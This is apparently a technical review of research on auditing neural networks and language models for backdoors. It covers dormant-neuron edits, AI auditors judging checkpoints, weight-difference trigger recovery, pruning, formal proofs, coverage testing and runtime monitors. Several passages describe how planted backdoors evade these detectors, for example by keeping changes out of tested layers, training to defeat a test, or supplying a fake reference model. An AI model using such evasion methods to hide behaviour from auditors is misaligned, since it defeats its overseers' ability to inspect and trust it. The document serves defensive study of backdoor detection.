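The Gaperon backdoors entered during pretraining, the long initial training on general text, while DeCNIP's targets came from later fine-tuning or editing. There is only weak evidence that pretraining spreads a backdoor across the model and fine-tuning concentrates it in a few neurons, because the studies also measured different things. Lasnier and colleagues ranked attention heads, Kulumba and colleagues followed a signal through the residual stream, and Li and colleagues selected neurons whose average activity changed.

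A single backdoor could produce all of these results. In the two-neuron network, the backdoor runs entirely along a silent direction. Yet if x takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often, the average output of h₁ rises from 1.5 to 2.5 when the pixel lights up. DeCNIP's first test would select h₁ as critical if the threshold were low enough.

Bouger and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the role of training. They added further backdoors to the 8B Gaperon model, which already had two from pretraining. Removing a language backdoor from pretraining weakened the later lower-case backdoor, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors. Backdoors from different stages of training can therefore depend on some of the same parts of a model. The correlation between distance and suppression was 0.72, weaker than in the Llama model, so the training stage may still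 matter.

The behaviour itself is another possible explanation. Switching to French can use heads that a bilingual model already needs, while answering a forbidden request has to overcome a learned refusal. To help separate these explanations, researchers could fine-tune the French trigger into an otherwise similar model and repeat both the patching and the neuron measurements.

### If most neurons have one job

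In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are not hard to interpret one at a time. The silent-direction argument might seem to depend on the opposite. One of the best-known confusing neurons, in an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. The article also quotes sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch.

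Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are mostly sparse, predictable and easy to describe. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) notes that the companion paper's sparsity figures come from a single model. In that model, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the tested parts raised the prediction loss by just 2.9%. Across 23 other tests of the same kind, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The biggest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

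The weak activity that researchers discard in such a test could still include a backdoor's signal, because ordinary text does not contain the trigger.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when that neuron fires does not mention the name.

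This distinction is useful for finding backdoors. In the two-neuron network, both neurons respond identically to x on clean pictures, so a description of when they fire would be the same for both. But their outgoing weights are −3 and 1, so an auditor who examined their contributions would see that they push the score in opposite directions. That would be a reason to investigate, even though neither neuron is dormant or has two obvious jobs.

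But even if each neuron has one function, a combination of neurons can carry a signal that can't be seen in any single neuron. Shone and Dunlap themselves found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Examining neurons one at a time could therefore help an auditor understand a suspicious combination, but the auditor would first have to find it.

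Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The models they tested included some with planted backdoors, and they found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviour. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which is another reason to doubt that fine-tuned backdoors usually occupy new, silent neurons. This comparison would not be possible for Gaperon's language triggers, because the triggers were in the training text from the start and there is no earlier clean version of the model.

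## Auditing language models whose dormant neurons had been rewritten, 2026

Shone and Dunlap could compare each neuron before and after fine-tuning because they had the original model. Someone who downloads a language model may have only the finished weights. In November 2026, Yuchen Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether an auditor with only the finished weights could find a backdoor in neurons that used to be dormant. Zeng's team had rewritten the neurons, so they knew which models contained a backdoor and could check the auditor's answers.

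### Switching neurons off

The three models in the study all have gated feed-forward layers. In the usual SwiGLU version, a neuron computes

output = SiLU(g·r) × (u·r),

where r is the layer's input and g and u are two vectors of incoming weights. The layer multiplies this output by a vector of outgoing weights, d, and adds the result to the residual stream. Since the SiLU is almost never exactly zero, a search for neurons with zero output would find almost nothing.

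The researchers therefore measured how much neurons matter to the model's predictions, not how active they are. They held the SiLU value at zero for a chosen set of neurons, left all the weights alone, and compared the next-token probabilities on clean text before and after. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for next-token probabilities is

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q),

where p is a token's original probability, q is its probability with the neurons switched off, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If two tokens start at 50% each and move to 52.2% and 47.8%, it is about 0.001. A set of neurons counts as dormant if the average KL over the sampled text stays below a chosen tolerance.

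In two of the models, Qwen3.6-27B and Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the researchers could switch off 128 neurons in the last feed-forward layer with a mean KL divergence below 0.001. In the Nemotron model, that is about 1% of the layer. A standard inequality implies that switching them off moved, on average, at most 2.2 percentage points of probability from some tokens to others. The researchers measured this at 20,000 positions in text they had not used to choose the neurons, including transcripts of AI agents at work and answers to maths, science and coding questions.

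The definition applies to a set of neurons because testing them one at a time can miss neurons that do the same job, as can happen when filters are deleted one at a time. The researchers also found that choosing neurons by their joint effect gave a much lower KL than choosing those with the smallest contributions to the residual stream, so low activity is only a rough guide to low importance.

A neuron that matters only rarely can have a low average KL divergence, just as it can have a low average activation, so a detector for a rare word could still be classed as dormant. The researchers stress that a neuron is dormant only relative to the text they measured it on.

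Fewer than ten dormant neurons could be rewritten to carry a triggered command with little effect on the model's behaviour on clean inputs. Ordinary testing would probably not have raised suspicion. On a benchmark of 88 terminal tasks, the original Qwen model completed 41 and two edited versions completed 37 each, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Two AI auditors without a reference model

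For the audits, the researchers used 114 edited checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and 103 unedited ones. The edited set contained 19 versions for each combination of three base models and two types of trigger. The unedited set contained the three base models and other public models.

The auditors were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each had a fresh session for every checkpoint and up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. Neither had the original weights, the trigger, the code for the edit or any hint about where to look. They could answer that the checkpoint was tampered with or clean, or that they could not tell.

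| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

The last column includes four audits that failed. Astra found more of the edits than Opus did but never labelled a checkpoint clean. Opus usually labelled clean checkpoints correctly, but it also labelled 47 edited ones clean.

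An abstention from Astra is better evidence that a model is clean than a "clean" verdict from Opus. If half the checkpoints in a large collection were edited and both auditors performed as they did here, about 22% of the checkpoints on which Astra abstained would be edited, compared with 31% of those Opus judged clean.

Both auditors raised few false alarms, but these could still outnumber the real finds if backdoors are rare. If one checkpoint in a thousand were edited, Astra would raise about 13 false alarms for every edit it found, at the rates in the table. That estimate is rough because it is based on a single false alarm among 103 checkpoints.

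Microsoft's public announcement, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), describes the threat as detectable by frontier agents. That is true of most of these checkpoints, but Opus missed more than four in ten of them. Each auditor examined each checkpoint only once, so the results don't show whether a second audit would have reached the same verdict.

In an earlier exploratory audit, a session with Claude Opus 5 found all seven rewritten neurons in a Nemotron checkpoint and recovered part of the hidden command. The audit was less impressive than it looked. The session's instructions contained an example that happened to name one of those neurons, and a parallel session on the unedited model mistook a strong activation found in many ordinary language models for evidence of tampering.

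### Five measurements of the weights

Microsoft Research also built a simpler detector, which reads the weights and never runs the model. It combines five measurements of the last feed-forward layer.

Two of them came from consulting an AI model that had seen the code for the edit. They examine every neuron and keep the most extreme score:

- The three-projection sum is ln|g| + ln|u| + ln|d|, where the bars denote a vector's length. It looks for a neuron whose three weight vectors are, taken together, unusually long or short for the layer.
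- Rank agreement ranks the neurons by each of the three lengths separately. It looks for a neuron that is near the top or bottom of all three rankings.

The researchers derived the other three from their own analysis of the edits. These examine only the neuron with the longest outgoing vector:

- Gate and up alignment looks for incoming vectors g and u that point in nearly the same direction.
- Token alignment looks for an outgoing vector that points strongly towards a single token in the vocabulary.
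- Write magnitude looks for an outgoing vector that is much longer than is typical for the layer.

The three-projection sum is useful because it limits what a neuron could do, even if it does almost nothing on clean text. The SiLU never increases a number's magnitude, so the length of the neuron's contribution to the residual stream is at most

|g| × |u| × |d| × |r|².

A neuron can therefore make a large contribution only if this product is large, but a neuron with a large product may still contribute little in practice. If r has 4,096 numbers of typical size 1, then |r|² is about 4,096. A neuron whose three vectors have length 1 could contribute up to about 4,096, but only if g and u both point along r. If they point in directions unrelated to r, the contribution will typically be around 1 or less.

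Unlike the channel Lipschitz score for image models, the sum also stays the same if someone doubles u and halves d, a change that doesn't affect what the neuron does.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression on 151 checkpoints to convert a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability. They tested it on the other 66 and flagged any checkpoint with a probability above 50%.

| Measurements | Edited checkpoints flagged (of 35) | Clean checkpoints flagged (of 31) |
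|---|---|---|
| Three-projection sum | 29 | 14 |
| Rank agreement | 30 | 10 |
| Both of the above | 32 | 10 |
| Gate and up alignment | 27 | 4 |
| Token alignment | 27 | 3 |
| Write magnitude | 25 | 5 |
| These last three together | 28 | 3 |
| All five | 32 | 3 |

The broad measurements caught most of the edits but also flagged many clean models, so neurons with extreme weights are evidently common in clean models too. The more specific measurements missed more edits but raised fewer false alarms. The combined detector flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of the 31 clean ones.

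### How far these results extend

The edited test checkpoints closely resembled the ones the researchers fitted the detector on. All came from the same three base models and the same family of edits, and many differed only in the settings used to fit the edit. The random split put such near-copies in both the fitting and test sets. The detector may also have partly learned to recognise the three base models, because there were 38 edited versions of each and only one unedited original. Fitting the detector on two base models and testing it on the third would help rule this out.

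The test was also small, with 3 false alarms among 31 clean checkpoints, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate runs from about 2% to 26%. Even at the observed rate of 9.7%, a public hub that scanned 1,000 clean models would have to investigate about 97 of them.

All five measurements rely on knowing how the researchers made the edits, and they examine only one layer, so their results may not apply well to other kinds of weight edit. The AI auditors did not have that knowledge and could examine the whole model. Their results may apply more widely, but the researchers tested the auditors on the same edits.

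The researchers mostly tested the backdoors by giving the model a transcript and checking whether its most likely next tokens matched the command, supplying the command's earlier tokens each time. They also let the Nemotron model write freely. The command appeared in about 99% of these runs with a trigger. It also appeared in about 3 of 2,169 runs without one type of trigger, although the transcript test had found no such leaks. An auditor who ran the model many times would therefore have a small chance of seeing the command by accident.

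### Whether pruning would remove the edit

Fine-pruning seems well suited to removing a backdoor from neurons chosen because they were dormant. Microsoft Research noted that these neurons are natural candidates for pruning but did not establish whether any particular pruning rule would remove the edit.

Switching off 128 dormant neurons has little effect, but that finding describes the neurons before anyone rewrote them. In the edited Qwen and Nemotron models chosen for the main comparison, rewriting six or seven neurons changed predictions on clean text by a mean KL of 0.0011 to 0.0024, more than switching off 128 dormant neurons did in the original models. The two figures use slightly different averages, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the rewritten neurons were no longer among the least important in the layer. A defender who pruned neurons in order of their effect on clean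 text, starting with the smallest, might delete many harmless ones before reaching the rewritten ones.

The defender might still prune the rewritten neurons before the model's performance dropped much. A researcher could test this by repeating the 2018 pruning test on the edited models.

### Comparing a model with its original

If the auditor has the original weights, edits like Microsoft's are much easier to find. Every weight outside the rewritten neurons would be identical, so subtracting one set of weights from the other would reveal the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning after the edit would make this harder, because it changes weights throughout the model, but Microsoft Research expects a backdoor to stand out as a large change in a few vectors.

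In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliable detection requires this comparison and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Pogorelec also reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

A backdoor planted by fine-tuning on poisoned data is harder to find this way, because the whole model changes. Snigdha Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also from November 2026, still recovers part of the trigger from the weight differences. The backdoored models answer questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agree with whatever answer the user suggests.

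The method asks which token's processing the fine-tuning changed most. For each token k, it calculates

s(k) = average of |ΔW x(k)|,

where ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weight matrix and the same matrix in a trusted reference model. The vector x(k) is the token's typical input to that layer, measured by running the base model. The average covers the matrices that receive the input in one part of a layer. The method never runs the suspect model.

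s(k) is nearly useless on its own because fine-tuning any copy of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore subtracts each token's average score across clean fine-tunes and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. If a token scores 3, and clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, its final score is 8. A token with a raw score of 10 gets only 0.5 if clean models average 9 with a standard deviation of 2.

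The method outputs the word or word fragment with the highest final score in the early layers. Khilar fixed the procedure before the final test, which used eight backdoored SmolLM2-360M models and six backdoored GPT-2-medium models. In all 14, the top candidate was part of the trigger. Microsoft's detector, by contrast, only labels a checkpoint as edited or clean. But Khilar's method requires the trusted base model and clean fine-tunes of it (at least five, plus the reference). Khilar's models were all small and trained on one artificial task, so it is unclear whether the method would work on models as large as Microsoft's.

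The method failed against attackers who planned for it. It recovered none of 16 triggers when the attacker kept the backdoor out of the early layers and disguised the fact that those layers had not changed. It also recovered neither of two triggers, at any of four strengths, when the attacker trained the model to score low on the test. In those models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of a layer, but the method missed it because it reports only the highest score overall.

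A yes-or-no version of the test also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at an unusually low learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences removed these false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoored model in that run.

The weight changes that identify the trigger may not be the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In Microsoft's models, the rewritten neurons were the only change, so restoring them would remove the backdoor.

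### Reading the weights or running the model

An AI model can also interpret weight differences. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave GPT-6 Astra a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a small model, Gemma 3 270M. The summary listed the tokens that the changes affected most, and a brief described what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored versions wrote code that contacted the wrong web address.

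Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and described the change correctly in all 40 cases. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the lines that revealed the backdoor, and one when the brief permitted the change of address. These controls suggest that Astra was using the evidence on the page, but it did not do significantly better than a short script that applied a fixed rule to the same page.

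In an earlier experiment by Bulut, an AI model compared one backdoored and one clean fine-tune side by side and picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored ones.

Running the model worked at least as well as reading the weights. Bulut ran the base model and the suspect model on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that the suspect model made more likely. With this list, Astra found 46 of the 47 backdoors. It also found 41 of 48 in models fine-tuned through adapters (small added matrices), where the weight summary had revealed none. Half of that summary was empty for these models because the adapters changed only the attention layers.

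This worked because the backdoors made the attacker's address slightly more likely even on clean inputs. The argument from zero implies that the comparison would miss a backdoor that relied entirely on strictly silent neurons. Microsoft's edits are closer to that case, although their small effects on clean text might still be detectable.

Sampling text from a suspect model can also reveal very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested an earlier scanner's premise that a model may repeat its poisoned training data when sampled. For a backdoor related to Harry Potter, only one of 512 samples was related to Harry Potter. A model with a few rewritten neurons may have no poisoned training text to repeat.

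Comparing a model with its original depends on the auditor having the right original. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested an audit for models whose owners had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The audit compares a model's weights and internal activity with those of a reference model, and it missed only 4 of 57 altered models. But someone can defeat it by supplying the altered model as its own reference, because the difference is then zero.

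Microsoft Research recommends cryptographic signatures to help auditors obtain the right reference. A valid signature shows who signed the weights and that nobody has changed them since, but the model could already have contained a backdoor when it was signed.

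## When an auditor may ignore a neuron that has never fired

Leaving dormant neurons out of an audit would save a lot of work, since they can make up most of a layer. Whether an auditor can skip such neurons depends on which of these claims the audit has to support:

- The model behaves well on data like the sample.
- The model behaves well on every permitted input, meaning anything the system will accept, such as any image with pixel values between 0 and 1.
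- Nobody has tampered with the model.

A neuron is provably inactive if a calculation shows that it stays silent on every permitted input. Ignoring such a neuron is much safer than ignoring one that was only observed to be silent on a sample of inputs.

| Claim | Auditor skips ReLU neurons that were silent on a sample | Auditor skips provably inactive neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour on data like the sample | Survives, with a small error | Survives |
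| Good behaviour on every permitted input | Does not survive | Survives |
| No tampering | Does not survive | Does not survive |

The claim about tampering fails in both columns because it concerns where the weights came from, not what they do. Microsoft Research chose neurons for its backdoors because they were dormant, so an auditor who skipped such neurons could have missed the only evidence of tampering. Even a neuron that can never fire might contain evidence, for example if an attacker tried to plant a backdoor there and failed.

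### What silence on a sample establishes

Suppose a neuron fires on a share p of all inputs. The probability that it stays silent on n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if an auditor sees no firings in n inputs, they can be 95% confident that the neuron fires on at most about 3/n of all inputs. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

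If a neuron never fires on 10,000 images, the limit on how often it fires on similar images is 0.03%, so removing it could change the network's answer on at most that share of them. That limit is usually low enough to support a claim about ordinary data.

The inputs have to be independent, and tokens from the same document are not. If 20 million tokens came from 20,000 documents, it would be safer to set n to 20,000 and conclude that the neuron fires in at most one document in about 6,700.

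The auditor also shouldn't test the neurons on the same sample used to choose them. If 1,000 neurons each fire on 0.03% of images, about 50 of them will stay silent on a sample of 10,000 by chance. A second sample avoids this problem. If none of the chosen neurons fires on n new inputs, the rule gives an upper bound on how often at least one of them fires.

In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) found the neurons in small image classifiers that were either always off or always on for the training images, then ran the classifiers on the test images. Between 0.6% and 1.2% of these neurons changed state on at least one test image, depending on the dataset.

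Smooth networks rarely produce exact zeros, so an auditor can instead switch the chosen neurons off and count the new inputs on which the model's answer changes. If it changes on none of n inputs, the same rule implies that the true rate of such changes is probably below 3/n.

None of this protects against a trigger chosen by an attacker, because the rule assumes that future inputs will come from the same source as the sample. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is the number 0xdeadbeef. There are about 4.3 billion numbers of that length, so ten million random tests would miss the fault 99.8% of the time. The rule would then correctly put the failure rate on random inputs below 3 in 10 million, but someone who knows the number could make the program fail every time.

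A very low firing rate isn't evidence that a neuron is safe either, because a backdoor's trigger has to be rare in ordinary data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the model would be visibly inaccurate if the trigger were common.

### Proof by interval bounds

To make a claim about every permitted input, the auditor has to calculate the largest total a neuron can reach. If each of the neuron's inputs lies in a known interval, the auditor can easily bound this total by setting inputs with positive weights to their highest values and inputs with negative weights to their lowest, then adding the weighted inputs and the bias.

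Consider a neuron with two inputs between 0 and 1, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −3. Its largest possible total is

2 × 1 − 1 × 0 − 3 = −1.

The largest possible total is negative, so the neuron can never fire. With a bias of −1 instead, the largest total is 1, so the neuron can fire. But if the first input never exceeds 0.4 in the auditor's sample, the total never exceeds 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 there. Both neurons then output zero on the whole sample, so the sample can't distinguish them.

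In an image classifier's first layer, the bound is exact because a picture can set each pixel separately. The picture that excites a neuron most is bright wherever the neuron's weights are positive and dark everywhere else. It will often look like static, but the classifier would still accept it. Suppose a neuron has 784 input pixels, each between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.05 for half of them and −0.05 for the rest. Its total before the bias can reach 19.6, so proving that it can never fire requires a bias below −19.6. On ordinary pictures, the positive and negative terms largely cancel, so a negative bias much closer to zero may be enough to keep the neuron silent.

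In deeper layers, the auditor uses the bounds on one layer's outputs as the input intervals for the next. The resulting bounds can be too loose, because the calculation treats inputs as independent even when they depend on each other. For example, suppose two neurons output x and 1 − x, where x is between 0 and 1, and a third neuron adds their outputs and has a bias of −1.5. The interval calculation allows both outputs to be 1 at once, which gives a maximum total of 0.5. But the outputs always add up to 1, so the total is always −0.5 and the third neuron never fires. An auditor using interval bounds can therefore miss an inactive neuron, but apart from rounding errors will never wrongly label a neuron inactive.

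A neuron that can fire may still be safe to ignore if it can barely change the score. The trigger-pixel neuron outputs at most 1 and has an outgoing weight of −5, so it can shift the score by at most 5. With an outgoing weight of 0.001, it could shift the score by at most 0.001. The auditor has to add up these limits over all the neurons they want to skip, since a thousand such neurons could together shift the score by 1.

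### Exact proofs and lossless compression

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam developed a more exact test to make networks smaller. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), they removed neurons from ReLU networks without changing the output for any permitted input. They described the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem that combines ordinary variables with yes-or-no choices. Each neuron has one such choice. If it is "off", the neuron's output must be zero, and if it is "on", the output must equal the neuron's total. A solver then searches for the permitted input that maximises a particular neuron's total. If the maximum is below zero, the neuron is provably inactive for every permitted input, and they can delete it.

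Because the program includes all the earlier layers, its constraints would keep the sum of x and 1 − x at 1. The solver can sometimes stop before it finds the exact maximum, because any upper bound below zero proves that the neuron is inactive, and any single input that makes the neuron fire disproves it.

The method also finds neurons that are always on. Such a neuron's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so the method can sometimes merge the neuron with others.

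Serra and colleagues tested this on handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers. They could not remove any neurons after ordinary training, but they could after training with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the sizes of the weights to the loss and pushes many of them towards zero. With 100 neurons in each layer and a mild penalty, they removed an average of 18.6 neurons from the first layer and 11.1 from the second, and accuracy was slightly higher than without the penalty (98.14% against 98.00%).

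Even if an ordinary network has many dormant neurons, an auditor may not be able to prove that any of them is inactive. Part of the reason may be that static-like images can make a neuron fire even if no image of a digit does.

The 2021 method searches for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a state, on or off, that no earlier input has put them in. It repeats the search until no such input exists, which proves that every neuron not yet seen in both states is always on or always off. On CIFAR-10 it was typically 183 times faster than the earlier method. But the largest networks in the main experiments had five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800, and some runs still exceeded a three-hour limit. The most accurate CIFAR-10 network classified about 60% of images correctly, compared with about 94% for the ResNet-18 networks in many of the backdoor experiments. For a convolutional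 network, Serra and colleagues relied on the training images alone, without a proof. They say their exact approach does not work for very large networks.

The same study found that some connections to and from provably inactive neurons had large weights. A method that prunes the smallest weights first would have kept some of these connections until it had removed 99% of all connections. An auditor who looks for unusually large weights might therefore flag a neuron that can never fire.

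For some neurons, a much simpler proof needs only the signs of the inputs, weights and bias. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) proves that certain neurons in a very small image network are always on because their inputs, weights and biases are never negative. Similarly, a neuron can never fire if its inputs are never negative and neither its weights nor its bias is positive. A program could check these signs in a network of any size, but few trained neurons are likely to meet the condition. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas rounding changed the small network's scores by about 0.00003. An auditor should therefore check that the largest possible sum of the neuron's weighted inputs and bias is clearly below zero.

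These proofs do not carry over well to most current language models, whose SwiGLU neurons almost never output exactly zero. The version of SwiGLU described earlier also has no bias, so if a vector r makes a neuron's gate negative, the opposite vector makes it positive. An auditor who knows only the length of r therefore can't prove that the gate stays negative. They could still calculate an upper limit on the size of the neuron's contribution from the lengths of its three weight vectors, as in Microsoft's audit.

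Any such proof also depends on which inputs are permitted. In one test, Serra and colleagues assumed that a digit's total brightness was between 15 and 320, the range in their data, instead of between 0 and 784. This often made the calculation faster, but the proof would not cover a brighter picture, which an attacker could submit unless the system rejects it. The proof covers only the exact network the auditor examined, so fine-tuning or pruning an earlier layer could make a provably inactive neuron fire.

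### Neuron coverage

If an auditor can't prove that a neuron is inactive, they can try to make it fire and see what happens. Software testers do something similar when they measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. Pei and colleagues adapted this idea to neural networks in 2017:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input) / (all neurons).

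Ten random inputs were enough to run all the code in each of the systems they tested, but neuron coverage never exceeded 34%. Even the full test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers. (An uncovered neuron is not necessarily dormant, since it may have fired below the threshold.)

The program DeepXplore takes several networks that do the same job and adjusts an input until they disagree, while also trying to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. It found thousands of errors, including one in which a driving network turned the wrong way when a picture of the road was slightly darker.

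Such a search could help an auditor by making a dormant trigger neuron fire. But some neurons in the fully connected layers were very hard to activate, and Pei and colleagues left those layers out when they measured the time to reach 100% coverage. An auditor who did the same might exclude the neurons that most needed testing.

Full coverage wouldn't rule out a backdoor either. In the toy network, the shared neuron max(0, x + 2t) fires on ordinary pictures, so a test set can cover it without lighting the trigger pixel. Tests can also cover neurons individually but miss what happens when they fire together. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. One picture could cover the "nose" neuron and another the "red" neuron, and the tests would still miss the mistake.

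Other researchers questioned whether higher coverage makes tests better. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons. The results for 10,000 digits were very different, so a coverage figure evidently means little without details of the network and the threshold.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, using a method designed to raise neuron coverage. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The study tested small adversarial changes to images, not backdoors, so it is only indirect evidence about trigger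 neurons.

DeepXplore may have succeeded more because of how it searched than because of coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that methods like it find faults because they search for adversarial inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that retraining on tests that raised coverage produced no better models than retraining on other tests.

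A newer measure, Neural Coverage, avoids thresholds by looking at how much neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower its value. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100, but two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Because it adds up values across neurons, greater variation elsewhere can hide a silent neuron's contribution of zero. A plain list of the neurons that no test has activated would be more useful to an auditor of dormant neurons.

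### Monitoring a model in use

Another option is to keep the dormant neurons and raise an alarm if one fires while the model is in use. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2019) proposed a more general version of this in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. Their monitor records which neurons are on and off for the training data. It then compares each new input's pattern with the recorded ones and warns if none is similar enough. In their tests, the monitors flagged a significant share of the network's errors with few false alarms.

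The rule of three is more useful here than against a chosen trigger. If none of the dormant neurons fires on 30,000 new clean inputs, an alarm connected to them should go off on at most about one clean input in 10,000. The alarm responds when the attacker uses the trigger, so the auditor doesn't have to guess it.

But a monitor only detects a backdoor that changes what it records. The table below applies two kinds of monitor to the toy backdoors from earlier sections, with x strictly between 0 and 1. One records whether each neuron is on or off, and the other records the range of each neuron's outputs.

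| Neurons | Clean output | Output with the pixel fully lit | New on–off pattern? | Outside the clean range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, 2t − 1) | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| max(0, x + 2t) | 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 | No | Yes |
| max(0, 2 − 2x − 2t) | 0 to 2 | 0 | Yes | Barely |
| max(0, 1 + x + t) and max(0, 1 + x − t) | 1 to 2 each | 2 to 3 and 0 to 1 | No | Yes |

Using both monitors would catch all four backdoors when the pixel is fully lit. But if the pixel is only 30% lit and x is 0.4, the pair in the last row outputs 1.7 and 1.1. Both neurons are on and within their clean ranges, yet the score falls from 0.2 to −1.0, which moves the picture to the attacker's class. Neither monitor would flag this, because neither checks how the two outputs are related.

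If the similarity threshold allows a difference of one neuron, the monitor will produce fewer false alarms, but it will also miss a backdoor that switches on only one of the neurons it checks.

### The precedent in computer chips

Chip designers faced a similar problem before anyone pruned a backdoored network. A chip's design can contain malicious circuitry that does nothing until someone supplies a secret input, and ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it.

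*Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) proposed unused circuit identification. When one signal feeds into another and the two are equal throughout the design tests, the method flags the circuitry between them as suspicious because it had no visible effect.

Hicks and colleagues' system, BlueChip, then replaces the suspicious circuitry with hardware that raises an alert whenever the chip would have used it, and software computes the correct result instead. If the tests missed a harmless circuit, the chip therefore runs slower but still gives correct answers. BlueChip stopped all the attacks they tried, with little loss of speed.

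This safeguard would be hard to copy in a neural network. Software can reproduce a processor's instructions because the manual defines what each one should do. No one has specified what a particular neuron should output, so a defender who removes a rare-word detector has nothing reliable to replace it with.

Sturton, Hicks and colleagues (2011) showed in *Defeating UCI* that malicious circuits don't have to look unused. They searched systematically through small circuits and found some with hidden behaviour that passed the design tests without being flagged by the 2010 method. They used the results to build a backdoor into an open-source processor so that an ordinary program could gain the operating system's privileges. The shared-neuron networks from 2018 defeated pruning in much the same way.

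Removing unused parts of a language model can also be dangerous. Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) that deleting low-importance weights can switch on hidden behaviour. Auditors should therefore examine the version of a model that people will run.

### Backdoors that no efficient audit can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for some kinds of model, no test can detect every backdoor if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their results cover two kinds of auditor.

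A black-box auditor can run the model but can't see inside it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient black-box auditor could find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Only the holder of a secret key can produce inputs that activate the backdoor, and seeing some of those inputs doesn't help anyone else make new ones. This also limits what an exact solver could do in practice, because a solver that could quickly find an activating input could forge signatures.

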